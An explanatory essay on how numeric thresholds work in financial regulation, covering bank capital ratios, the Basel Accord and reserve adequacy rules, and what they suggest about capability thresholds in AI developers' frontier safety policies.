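# Numeric thresholds in financial regulation and what they teach about AI capability thresholds

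## What is a regulatory threshold, and what is an AI capability threshold?

A regulatory threshold is a stated value or condition at which a rule's consequences begin. Financial regulators have used them for well over a century. Well-known examples include the international rule that a bank hold capital worth at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the rule of thumb that a country keep enough foreign currency to pay for three months of imports, and the $50 billion in assets above which American law for some years placed a bank under stricter supervision. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models in the industry, have written their own capability thresholds. These specify in advance what a model would have to be able to do before the company must guard it more closely or withhold it.

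### From harm to consequence

A rule exists to prevent some harm. The regulator has to act before that harm happens, so it acts on the risk, which is the chance of the harm together with its size. Because the regulator cannot read risk directly off a firm's books, it picks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk, and sets a threshold on it. The consequence is what happens to a firm on the wrong side of that threshold.

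| | Bank capital | Currency reserves | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Depositors and other creditors lose money in a bank failure | A country cannot pay for imports or repay foreign lenders | Someone uses a model to build a weapon that kills many people |
| Risk | Chance and size of losses beyond what the bank can absorb | Chance and length of a collapse in export income or foreign credit | Chance that such a person succeeds because of the model |
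| Proxy | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Reserves divided by monthly imports | Results of tests for weapons-related skill |
| Threshold | 8 percent | Three months | Significant help to people with basic technical training |
| Consequence | Supervisors refuse the bank's applications and order it to raise capital | A warning to the government and its lenders, seldom a legal penalty | The developer adds safeguards or withholds the model |

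Much depends on which proxy a threshold uses. Tufts and Moloney (2022), in *The History of Supervisory Expectations for Capital Adequacy*, trace American bank capital through several ratios. Between 1930 and 1935, the capital of national banks fell from 13.3 to 10.2 percent of their total assets, but rose from 23 to 36.4 percent of their assets other than cash and government debt, because the banks had moved heavily into both. A supervisor could therefore have concluded that the banks had become weaker or much safer, depending on the ratio used.

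### Capital and reserves in numbers

Capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. This part of the bank's funding belongs to shareholders, who take losses before depositors do. Foreign reserves, by contrast, are assets, such as dollars and gold, that a central bank can spend when the country's ordinary foreign income fails. A country that imports $2 billion of goods a month and holds $6 billion in reserves has three months of import cover.

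A small bank with $100 million in assets might hold $20 million in government bonds, $40 million in mortgages and $40 million in business loans. If it owes its depositors $94 million, its capital is $6 million. Its leverage ratio, capital divided by total assets, is 6 percent. (Real leverage ratios also count some commitments off the balance sheet, such as loans promised but not yet drawn.) To get risk-weighted assets, the regulator multiplies each asset by a factor for its assumed riskiness and adds up the results. If the factors are zero for government bonds, one half for mortgages and one for business loans, risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40, or $60 million, and the capital ratio is 6 divided by 60, or 10 percent.

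Now suppose the bank has to write off $2 million of its business loans. Assets drop to $98 million and capital to $4 million. Risk-weighted assets are now $58 million, so the capital ratio is 6.9 percent. The bank is still solvent and no depositor has lost money, but the ratio is below 8 percent. To get back to 8 percent, the bank can raise about $640,000 from shareholders or replace $8 million of business loans with government bonds. The rule is meant to take effect at this stage, while the bank still has capital to absorb further losses.

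Suppose instead that the loans stay good, and the bank sells all its government bonds and lends the proceeds to businesses. Total assets are unchanged, so the leverage ratio stays at 6 percent. Risk-weighted assets rise to $80 million, and the capital ratio drops to 7.5 percent. Only the weighted ratio reflects the riskier lending, which is the argument for using weights. According to Federal Reserve History's *Bank Capital Standards* (2024), American regulators proposed risk-adjusted ratios soon after they imposed simple ones in 1981, because they feared that the simple ones encouraged banks to take on risky assets. But a weighted ratio is misleading if the weights are wrong. In 1939 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, had refused to favour any class of asset, arguing that banks would crowd into whatever the rule preferred. Regulators now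 impose both kinds of ratio.

### Why a number instead of a judgement

For most of the twentieth century, American supervisors judged a bank's capital case by case. In 1952 the Federal Reserve's governors concluded that no formula could remove the need for "the exercise of sound judgment". Ten years later the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, replaced capital ratios as his main test with eight factors, including the quality of a bank's management and the character of its owners. Lawyers call a requirement such as "adequate capital" a standard and one such as "at least 8 percent" a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by whether the law gets its content before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard.

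Bank failures in the 1970s and early 1980s changed the regulators' minds. They wanted comparability, among other things. Three federal agencies supervised different groups of banks, and when the FDIC adopted its capital regulation under a 1983 statute, it expected uniform minimums across the agencies to end disparities in how they treated banks.

They also wanted orders that would stand up in court. The Comptroller had tried to make the First National Bank of Bellaire hold a specified minimum ratio, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that the evidence did not support the requirement. Congress then gave the agencies power to issue "capital directives", and the trade newspaper American Banker reported that the same court later held an FDIC decision to issue one to be beyond judicial review. A numeric minimum alone had not been enough. The Comptroller had one for Bellaire, but lacked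 the authority to apply it without first proving that it was right for that particular bank.

The remaining advantage of a numeric threshold is that it gives banks less room to plead their case. When the Federal Reserve ordered a Utah bank, Continental Bank and Trust, to raise more capital in 1956, the bank's president objected that the Fed should not be free to impose whatever conditions it liked. The dispute lasted years and ended only when new managers agreed to find the money. Almost anything about a bank is relevant to whether its capital is "adequate", so a bank can always find something more to argue. A published minimum that is the same for everyone narrows the argument. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) makes a related point about rules in general: people who disagree about much else can still agree on what a rule requires. Two examiners who disagree about the quality of a bank's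 managers can easily agree that its capital ratio is 7.5 percent.

A regulator who replaces judgement with a number loses accuracy in individual cases. Kaplow discusses the tendency of rules to be over- and underinclusive, that is, to catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A careful bank at 7.9 percent is in breach, while a reckless one at 8.1 percent is not. Regulators have tried to reduce this problem by keeping some judgement for banks above the minimum. Under the FDIC's regulation, a bank below the minimum was in violation and the agency would deny any application it made, but the minimum was sufficient only for banks that were already sound and well managed. Using a number also moves discretion from the examiner who visits the bank to whoever wrote the number, which fits Schauer's treatment of rules in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) as largely devices for allocating power.

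### One bank or the whole system

Microprudential rules aim to keep each firm safe, while macroprudential rules aim to keep the whole financial system stable. These aims can conflict. When the small bank above sheds $8 million of business loans to repair its ratio, it makes itself safer, but if every bank sheds loans in the same month, businesses lose their credit, more of them default, and all the banks are worse off.

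Capital ratios began as microprudential rules and later served macroprudential purposes as well. The supervisors who wrote the 8 percent rule in 1988 already hoped to strengthen the international banking system, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. But their rule measured one bank at a time and took no account of what the others were doing. The committee did not add requirements aimed at the system itself until after the crisis of 2007–2009. It then introduced a countercyclical buffer, meant to restrain banks in a general credit boom and reduce their losses in the bust, and required extra capital for banks whose failure would endanger others.

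### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer publishes which safeguards it will use for which model capabilities or risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the time of its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which are descriptions of the level of model ability at which the policy requires more safeguards or a halt.

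A developer usually starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. For example, a person with an ordinary science degree might want to make a biological weapon but lack the expertise. The developer works out what a model would have to be able to do to supply that expertise, and a description of that ability becomes the threshold. The developer then tests new models against it, trying to draw out everything they can do, since weaker testing would understate the danger. If a model comes close to the threshold, the developer must strengthen two kinds of protection. One guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. The other limits what users can get the model to do. If the protections are not ready, the developer must wait. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the policies and for halting development in eight.

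Anthropic (2026), which published the first such policy in September 2023, describes its principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model passed a capability threshold, stricter safeguards would apply. The company grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it activated the third level for relevant models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic has since loosened what it commits to do when a model passes a threshold. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and separately lists more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. A developer can also hold a model back whether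 or not a threshold requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

Most of these thresholds are described in words, which makes it harder to tell whether they have been crossed. The bank at 7.5 percent knows its ratio, but Anthropic found that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold and was unsure whether they had passed it. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high.

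### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

Developers and legislators can attach consequences to things other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares the main options in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply. For example, a law might require a safety report on any model trained with more than a fixed number of floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. Compute is easy to count, and more of it has generally meant a more capable model. But compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it, so a fixed threshold may miss small dangerous models and cover large harmless ones. The Forum would use compute thresholds only as a first filter.

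A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Aviation regulators, for example, specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers don't have comparable records or understanding, and the Forum thinks reliable risk estimates are not yet possible.

A capability threshold falls between a compute threshold and a risk threshold. Whether a model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen is a far more direct indicator of danger than the size of its training run, and developers can test for it without estimating how many people would die. But the test doesn't account for how people will actually use the model, which is part of the risk.

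### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Critics of thresholds often call them arbitrary. The word covers three different complaints, and early American bank rules happen to illustrate all of them.

A threshold may be arbitrary because someone chose it without evidence. In 1914 the Comptroller asked Congress to stop national banks from taking deposits of more than ten times their capital. In the passage of his report that Tufts and Moloney quote, he relies on the opinion of "many practical bankers and experienced economists" and offers no figures on failures or losses.

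A threshold may be arbitrary because several values are equally defensible. The Comptroller's rule would have allowed a bank with $10 of capital to take $100 of deposits, so its capital would be about 9.1 percent of its assets. In 1939 the FDIC wanted capital to be 10 percent of assets. Both agencies chose a ratio of one to ten, but one applied it to deposits and the other to assets. It is hard to imagine a study that would have shown that 10 percent was right and 9.1 percent was wrong.

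A threshold may also be arbitrary because it is sharp while the underlying risk is gradual. Under the National Banking Act of 1864, a new bank needed $50,000 of capital in a town of fewer than 6,000 people and $100,000 in a town just over that size. One more family moving in could double the requirement, though it would hardly change the danger to depositors.

These complaints need different responses. Research can supply missing evidence, but where the evidence supports several values equally well, a regulator can only pick one and give reasons. However good the evidence is, cases just above and just below the threshold will be treated very differently unless the regulator makes the consequences gradual too.

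### Data or decision

Some thresholds mark a fact, such as zero capital, below which a bank owes more than it owns. The 8 percent line is one that regulators chose. Perfect statistics might show that a bank with a 6 percent capital ratio has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, a bank at 8 percent has a 1 percent chance, and a bank at 10 percent has a 0.5 percent chance. In that case, the risk would fall as capital rose, with no natural stopping place. A regulator who stopped at 8 percent would be accepting a 1 percent chance of failure, presumably because more safety would cost borrowers and shareholders too much.

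Whether a threshold is data or a decision depends on what settles its position once all the evidence is in. If it is data, it marks where danger begins and can be right or wrong like any other measurement. Whoever measures best should set it, and only new measurements justify moving it. If it is a decision, it is a choice about how much risk and cost to accept. Evidence informs that choice, but two competent people with the same evidence may draw the line in different places, and whoever draws it has to justify it and answer for the result.

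A recent case shows how the two views lead to different questions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company declared this threshold met based on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model, taken alone, did not meet the threshold. Someone who regards the threshold as data will ask whether the forecast is accurate, while someone who regards it as a decision will ask who at Anthropic made the determination and what the company is now bound to do.

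## Where did the rules for national currency reserves come from?

The rule of thumb that reserves should cover three months of imports dates from the 1950s. Little private capital crossed borders then, so countries needed foreign currency mainly to pay for goods. If the price of its main export collapsed, a country could draw on its reserves to keep importing while it adjusted. Without reserves, it had to cut spending at once, which could cause a recession. Countries that traded more had more to lose from such a shock, so imports were a natural measure of how much to hold. *Research on the Demand for International Reserves* (Aizenman and Genberg, 2012) puts the usual rule of thumb under Bretton Woods, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, at three to four months of imports.

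### Why three months?

*Indicators Used for the Assessment of the Reserve Adequacy* (Csávás and Csom-Bíró, 2017) traces the rule that a country should hold reserves worth three months of imports to a 1958 publication of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. The countries under review at the time held between three and six months' worth, and the IMF at first prescribed three to five, which was close to what they already held. Practitioners later settled on three, but there is no documented reason for that choice. IMF staff reviewed the rule in *Assessing Reserve Adequacy* (2011) and found little empirical support for three months as opposed to two or six.

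Economists developed a theory of reserves in the 1960s. Central Banking's *A new approach to liquidity management* describes their models as extensions of those that firms used to manage inventories and cash. A shop that keeps more stock ties up more money but is less likely to run out. Similarly, a country that holds reserves gives up the higher return that the money would earn as productive capital, but if it runs out, it has to cut output to close a gap in its foreign payments. The best level of reserves is where holding another dollar costs as much as the loss it is expected to prevent.

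At least the three-month rule is older than this work, although Central Banking presents both the three-month and six-month rules as results of it. Robert Heller, the first economist to derive an optimal level of reserves from costs and benefits, published in 1966, eight years after the IMF made its recommendation. The models also don't support a single rule for every country, since the best level depends on how volatile a country's trade is, how painful adjustment would be and how freely its exchange rate can move.

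### What the crises of the 1990s changed

In the crises in Mexico in 1994–95 and East Asia in 1997–98, the main danger came from capital flows rather than trade. Foreign lenders stopped renewing short-term loans, and investors and residents moved their money abroad. Such outflows can drain reserves much faster than a bad year for exports.

East Asia had seemed safer than Latin America because its countries traded more, ran sounder budgets and grew faster. But at the end of 1996, Korea's short-term debts, including those of its banks, were more than three times its reserves. Korea and Thailand then let their reserves, minus forward contracts and other obligations, fall almost to zero. Both governments disclosed little about these obligations, so investors misjudged how much foreign currency was available.

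A ratio of reserves to imports could not have revealed the problem, because it leaves out debt. Wijnholds and Kapteyn (2001), in *Reserve Adequacy in Emerging Market Economies*, called the three-month rule obsolete for this reason and proposed that reserves cover short-term debt plus an allowance for capital flight. An older rule already addressed capital flight by residents by comparing reserves with broad money, meaning the cash and bank deposits that people could try to exchange for dollars. Its usual benchmark is reserves equal to 20 percent of broad money.

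### A year without new borrowing

In March 1999 Pablo Guidotti, Argentina's deputy finance minister, proposed at a seminar in Bonn that countries should always be able to go a year without new foreign borrowing. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, took up the idea the next month at a World Bank conference. He said in *Mr Greenspan discusses recent trends in the management of foreign exchange reserves* (Greenspan, 1999) that a country's usable reserves should exceed all the foreign-currency debt repayments due over the next year, assuming lenders renew nothing. The proposal became known as the Guidotti-Greenspan rule.

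Greenspan thought that governments had for too long borrowed in whatever way was cheapest at the time, which usually meant for short periods. He suggested a further test, that the average maturity of a country's foreign liabilities exceed a threshold such as three years. He argued that long-term debt makes private creditors share the losses in a crisis. A lender whose loan matures next month can be repaid in full from the country's reserves, while someone who holds a ten-year bond can get out only by selling it, probably at a much lower price. Greenspan regarded the higher interest rate on long-term debt as an insurance premium, often well worth paying. If a country could not sell long-term debt at all, he took that as a sign that it was already running too much risk.

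Greenspan expected governments to look for ways around the rule. The IMF had identified more than $30 billion of emerging-market debt with put options, which let the lender demand early repayment, so a ten-year loan could fall due at once in a crisis. He wanted the rule to use the maturities that loans would have in a crisis, and to count the debts of banks that a government would have to rescue. Even then, the rule would not cover a rush by a country's own residents to buy foreign currency.

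For the long term, Greenspan preferred a standard he called "liquidity-at-risk", adapted from methods that large financial institutions used to measure their own exposure. A country would estimate its need for foreign currency under many combinations of exchange rates, commodity prices and borrowing costs, and how likely each combination was. It would then hold enough reserves to have a stated probability, such as 95 percent, of getting through a year without new borrowing. This is a risk threshold because it directly limits the probability of failure. A government that chose 95 percent would be explicitly accepting a one-in-twenty chance of running short. Greenspan conceded that most emerging economies could not yet apply such a standard, and that many would need time to meet even the simpler rule.

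The benchmark of reserves equal to 100 percent of short-term debt survived, but the maturity test and the probabilistic version did not catch on. The debt counted usually includes foreigners' claims in the country's own currency, which Greenspan had left out. Csávás and Csom-Bíró found no information on why the benchmark covers debt due within one year. They suspect the reason is that countries seldom publish a finer breakdown of debt by maturity. The IMF staff considered the 12-month cut-off essentially arbitrary. A crisis can last much longer or shorter than a year, and in practice lenders renew much of the debt that falls due.

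### The IMF's composite metric

In 2011 IMF staff tried to combine the different dangers in one measure for emerging economies, using a method they compared to the rules for bank capital. They first weighted each possible source of outflow by its relative riskiness and added up the results, much as a bank regulator computes risk-weighted assets. They then asked how large reserves should be relative to that total.

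The metric has four components. Export income represents the loss a country would suffer if foreign demand or prices fell. The staff preferred exports to imports because imports tend to fall in a crisis, which eases the pressure on reserves. Short-term debt represents loans that lenders may not renew, and broad money represents savings that residents may send abroad. Other portfolio liabilities are foreigners' holdings of longer-term debt and shares. The staff left out foreign direct investment, such as factories owned by multinationals, because they found no evidence that its owners sold their investments in times of stress.

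To find the weights, the staff identified past episodes of pressure on a currency. They counted a period as an episode if an index combining reserve losses, depreciation and interest rate rises was more than 1.5 standard deviations from its average. For each component that needed a weight, they calculated the percentage lost over a year and took the tenth percentile, a loss that only one episode in ten exceeded. They did this separately for countries with fixed and floating exchange rates, then adjusted and rounded the results.

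| Component | Fixed rate: measured loss (%) | Fixed rate: 2011 weight (%) | Fixed rate: weight since 2015 (%) | Floating rate: measured loss (%) | Floating rate: 2011 weight (%) | Floating rate: weight since 2015 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term debt | 24.4 | 30 | 30 | 24.4 | 30 | 30 |
| Other portfolio liabilities | 27.6 | 15 | 20 | 9.2 | 10 | 15 |
| Broad money | 12.4 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 5 | 5 |
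| Exports | 8.9 | 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 5 | 5 |

The adjustments were not all small. In countries with fixed rates, measured losses had been larger on other portfolio liabilities than on short-term debt, yet the staff gave those liabilities half the weight of short-term debt. They cited their own judgement and an alternative estimation method that pointed to a higher relative weight on short-term debt. They chose round numbers to avoid a false sense of precision. They called the choice of the tenth percentile essentially arbitrary, but expected it to affect the relative weights less than the absolute size of the losses.

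The staff also chose the adequacy band, and suggested that reserves of 100 to 150 percent of the metric might be adequate for a typical country. They had compared the metric with the frequency of crises, with falls in consumption and with the reserves that countries lost in 2008–09. Those losses were typically 10 percent of the metric and hardly ever more than 50 percent, which on its own would support a much lower threshold. The other two comparisons supported the band, since the estimated risk of a crisis levelled off above it and the large falls in consumption had all occurred below it. The staff acknowledged that the results left much to judgement, and that a country might reasonably want more or less than the band, depending on its circumstances and aversion to risk.

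### One country under three rules

Suppose a country with a floating currency has $8 billion in reserves. It imports $2 billion of goods a month and exports $20 billion a year. It owes foreigners $10 billion due within a year and has $12 billion in other portfolio liabilities. Its broad money is $24 billion.

With the current weights for a floating currency, the composite metric is 30 percent of 10, plus 15 percent of 12, plus 5 percent of 24, plus 5 percent of 20. That is 3 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 1, or $7 billion.

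| Rule | Minimum reserves | Actual reserves against the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of imports | $6 billion | 4 months | Pass |
| Guidotti-Greenspan | $10 billion | 80 percent of short-term debt | Fail |
| IMF composite, floating rate | $7 billion | 114 percent of the metric | Pass |
| IMF composite, fixed rate | $9.8 billion | 82 percent of the metric | Fail |

The country fails the Guidotti-Greenspan rule because the rule requires enough reserves to cover a year in which every lender refuses to renew its loans. The composite metric counts only 30 percent of that debt, and the amounts it adds for other outflows do not make up the difference. If the country pegged its currency, it would then fail the composite metric too, even with the same trade, debt and reserves, because the other three components have higher weights under fixed exchange rates.

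The country could meet the Guidotti-Greenspan rule by borrowing another $2 billion for ten years and adding it to reserves. This would cost $40 million a year if it paid two percentage points more on the loan than it earned on the reserves, which is about the median gap that IMF staff estimated for 2001–2007. It could instead replace $2 billion of its short-term debt with ten-year bonds. Reserves would stay at $8 billion, but they would now cover all the debt due within the year. If those bonds carried put options, however, the country would be as exposed as before.

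Real countries get conflicting results too. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the IMF can judge Argentina's reserves adequate by its metric even when they do not cover maturing short-term debt. The Council's *$3.2 Trillion (Actually a Bit More) Isn't Enough?* put China's reserves at more than 400 percent of short-term debt, which is comfortable by the debt rule, but only 15 percent of broad money, which is below the usual 20 percent benchmark. Choosing between these measures requires a judgment about which danger matters more, and the think tank puts most weight on short-term debt. In *It Is Time To Scrap the IMF's Reserve Adequacy Metric*, it criticizes the IMF's composite metric for failing to separate countries obviously short of reserves, such as Turkey and Argentina, from China, which it considers adequately covered.

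### Revisions and current practice

The IMF has changed the metric only modestly. In 2015, based on experience after 2008, it raised the weight on other portfolio liabilities by five percentage points. This raised the invented country's minimum from $6.4 billion to $7 billion. The IMF's Executive Board, which represents its member countries, discussed the method that January. Most directors agreed with it, but some objected to individual components and weights (IMF 2015).

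The IMF's *Guidance Note on the Assessment of Reserve Adequacy and Related Considerations* (2016) kept the band of 100 to 150 percent, explaining that a range reflected the uncertainty of the estimates. It told staff not to apply any metric mechanically. They may add a buffer for countries that depend heavily on commodities, and give broad money less weight where capital controls would keep residents' savings at home. For advanced economies, where the main worry is that banks cannot get foreign currency when markets stop functioning, the note recommends working through scenarios. For countries with little access to capital markets, it provides a separate tool that weighs the benefits of reserves against their cost.

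The old rules remain in use beside the new one. In 2015, three months of imports was still a common yardstick for low-income countries, although economists had questioned whether it suited them (IMF, *Assessing the Need for Foreign Currency Reserves*). The Philippine central bank still uses both three months of imports and full cover of short-term debt to judge whether its reserves are adequate. In March 2026 its reserves far exceeded both thresholds, at 7.1 months of imports and 3.9 times short-term debt, according to the Daily Guardian's *Philippine reserves settle at USD 107.5 billion*.

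The IMF now uses reserve adequacy as one of several indicators when it assesses individual economies, according to its latest review of countries' external positions (IMF 2026). Its staff also adjust the target to the country. The local outlet GBC reported in 2026 that the IMF had estimated Georgia's optimal level at around 145 to 150 percent of the metric, at the very top of the standard band, because of the country's particular vulnerabilities. In *Adequate Reserves Shield Economies From Shocks and Strengthen Resilience*, written for the IMF, Gourinchas (2026) notes that some countries hold more than their measurable needs, while the metric suggests that many low-income countries would benefit from holding more. Cost is one obstacle, since safe assets that a central bank can sell quickly earn relatively little.

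### Comparing with the neighbours

Governments have often judged their reserves against what similar countries hold. The 2011 staff paper warned that this probably added to the rapid growth of reserves, because perceived needs rose along with actual holdings. Suppose three similar countries each hold $10 billion and one increases its reserves to $14 billion. The average rises to $11.3 billion, so the other two look short of reserves although their risks have not changed. If they catch up, the first country loses its lead and may add more.

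One motive for building up reserves is to keep investors from seeing a country as weaker than its neighbour, which Aizenman and Genberg call "keeping up with the Joneses". By 2009 nearly 60 percent of emerging economies held more than any of the three traditional rules required, which were based on imports, short-term debt and broad money. Yet almost all the reserve managers who answered an IMF survey in late 2010 considered their own reserves "about right".

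The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Reserve Adequacy Assessments* concluded that the search for one simple formula to fit all countries was "likely to be futile". The office applied this conclusion to the IMF's 2011 metric too, although it considered the metric an improvement on the short-term debt rule. It found that the IMF's comparisons between countries were sometimes uninformative because the countries' circumstances differed too much, and it doubted that any formula could replace judgement based on close knowledge of a country. The office thought the right amount of reserves depends on how averse to risk a country's policymakers are, how far they will let the currency fall in a crisis and where else they can obtain foreign currency. Better statistics on past outflows would not settle the first two, because they are choices about what a country is willing to bear.

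The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that officials in several countries had a more practical objection. The metric had appeared just as the IMF was warning against excessive reserves, and they feared it would lead to pressure to cut their own while the world economy was still unsettled.

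## Why did bank capital rules settle on 8 percent?

Comparison with neighbours led countries to hold more currency reserves, but it led American banks to hold less capital. According to Herring's *The Evolving Complexity of Capital Regulation*, federal supervisors set no minimum ratio until 1981 and tried to keep each bank's capital in line with that of similar banks. Shareholders earn more per dollar invested when their bank borrows more, as long as its customers repay their loans, so banks had a constant incentive to let the ratio fall. A supervisor who looks only for outliers will notice if one bank in ten falls from 8 percent to 6, but not if all ten fall together over a decade.

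By one measure that Tufts and Moloney report, the capital of national banks fell from 14.2 percent in 1961 to 7.8 percent in 1975. At the end of 1974, capital was 3.89 percent of total assets at national banks with $5 billion or more in assets, and 6.47 percent at smaller ones. Two older restraints had disappeared in the 1930s. Deposit insurance left most depositors with little reason to care how much capital their bank held, and Congress ended the rule under which shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and then owe as much again.

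Supervisors did calculate ratios in these years. From 1956 the Federal Reserve used a form to calculate a recommended amount of capital by multiplying each class of asset by a risk factor. By 1972 the notes on the form described its requirements as "norms" that gave only "an initial presumption" about a particular bank. In January 1976 The Washington Post reported that Citibank and Chase Manhattan were on the Comptroller's list of problem banks. Nine days later one of the Comptroller's deputies, Robert Bloom, told Congress that there was "no magic formula or ratio" for picking out weak banks. His office did have a threshold, but used it only to decide which banks should get special attention. A bank crossed it when its criticized assets, meaning loans and other assets in which examiners had found weaknesses, came to 65 percent of its capital.

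### The American minimums of 1981 and 1985

In December 1981 the agencies stopped comparing banks with their peers and instead published numeric minimums. The Federal Reserve and the Comptroller asked for primary capital, mainly shareholders' funds and loan-loss reserves, of 6 percent of total assets at banks with less than $1 billion in assets and 5 percent at larger regional banks. The FDIC set a minimum of 5 percent for the banks it supervised. The 17 largest banking groups, whose capital had worried Congress most, had no numeric minimum until 1983, when the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller set theirs at 5 percent too.

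The 1985 rules replaced this patchwork with the same minimums for banks of every size. Primary capital had to be at least 5.5 percent of assets. Total capital, which could also include some instruments that resemble debt, had to be at least 6 percent. Four years earlier, the Comptroller had tried to impose a 7 percent requirement on the First National Bank of Bellaire, which was higher than either of the new minimums.

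Regulators treated the 6 percent requirement as provisional. Within months, H. Joe Selby, the acting Comptroller, told Congress that the regulation was "an interim step" towards a ratio that took account of risk. The FDIC was then proposing 9 percent of assets, half as much again, but Selby thought that a higher simple ratio would probably fail to strengthen the banks and might weaken them. As regulators had feared, many banks had responded to the simple ratios by taking on riskier assets, and Herring adds that they had also moved business off the balance sheet.

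### How the bargaining began

Other countries' rules differed in type as well as level. Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, found that at the start of 1975 continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted ratios, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio at all. Countries also disagreed about subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after paying its other creditors. German supervisors did not count it as capital, while those in Luxembourg let it make up as much as half of a bank's capital.

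These differences became a political problem because of a debt crisis that began in 1982, when Latin American governments started to default on large loans from Western banks, raising doubts about whether the banks were solvent. The next year the American government needed Congress to approve a larger contribution to the IMF. According to Amrein's *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, Congress used the occasion to demand a review of capital requirements for large banks. Congress also asked for international convergence, because it feared that stricter rules at home would put American banks at a disadvantage.

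American and European bankers complained most about their Japanese rivals, which traditionally held much less capital and could therefore lend more cheaply. Suppose that shareholders expect a 12 percent return and that deposits cost 5 percent. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $6 of capital and $94 of deposits must earn $5.42 a year to cover both. If it needs only $3 of capital, it must earn $5.21. On loans to large companies, where margins are small, that difference of 0.21 percentage points can decide which bank gets the business. In theory, shareholders of the bank with less capital should demand a higher return for the extra risk, but they may not if they expect a government rescue.

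In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed a leverage ratio of 5 percent to the central bank governors who met at the BIS. They rejected it but, at his initiative, instructed the Basel Committee to work towards common capital standards. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) shows from the committee's archives that the governors also gave its chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, the power to make recommendations without every member's support. He needed this power because Japan, France and Germany all opposed the work on common standards.

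The committee began by measuring the capital of large international banks under several definitions. Proposals followed for a total capital ratio of 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987. American regulators had been negotiating privately with the Bank of England, and in January 1987 the United States and Britain announced their own agreement, with a common definition of capital, risk weights and a capital charge for off-balance-sheet commitments. Japan joined later that year. The other members now faced a rule that would apply in New York, London and Tokyo whether or not they agreed to it, and in December the committee reached a common text.

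Historians disagree about what produced the breakthrough. Amrein sets out three accounts. Ethan Kapstein emphasizes British and American leadership and growing recognition of banking risks. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors emphasize competition and America's interest in making foreign banks carry the same burden. Drach's longer study adds that many European governments wanted convergence within Europe and better capitalized banks, so they were not simply giving in to pressure. None of these explanations involves evidence about how much capital a bank needs.

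### What the 8 percent was a percentage of

The Basel Accord of July 1988, also known as Basel I, required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of this had to be tier 1 capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could be tier 2, a mix of weaker forms of capital.

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) used risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent. The 10 percent weight was a national option that few countries took up. The others applied to typical assets as follows, where "industrial countries" means members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and a few other countries.

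| Asset | Risk weight | Capital required per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of industrial countries' governments | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to banks in industrial countries | 20% | $1.60 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 |
| Loans to private companies | 100% | $8 |

The committee acknowledged that these weights involved "some broad-brush judgements". A loan to the safest company required as much capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy. Herring explains that the committee avoided finer distinctions so that nobody could accuse it of directing credit. Banks soon learned to exploit the lack of distinction between safe and risky loans.

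The Basel Accord's 8 percent was not necessarily stricter than the American 6 percent, because it applied to risk-weighted assets rather than total assets. The small bank described earlier, with $100 million in total assets and $60 million in risk-weighted assets, needed $6 million of capital under the 1985 rule and $4.8 million under the Accord.

The negotiators argued longest over the numerator. German regulators wanted to count only equity. France had nationalized most of its international banks and could not easily sell new shares in them, so it wanted to count large amounts of long-term debt. The negotiators settled this by letting nearly everyone's preferred item into tier 2. French banks could count debt, and American banks could count much of their loan-loss reserves. Japanese banks, which owned many shares bought long ago at low prices, could count 45 percent of their unrealized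 gains.

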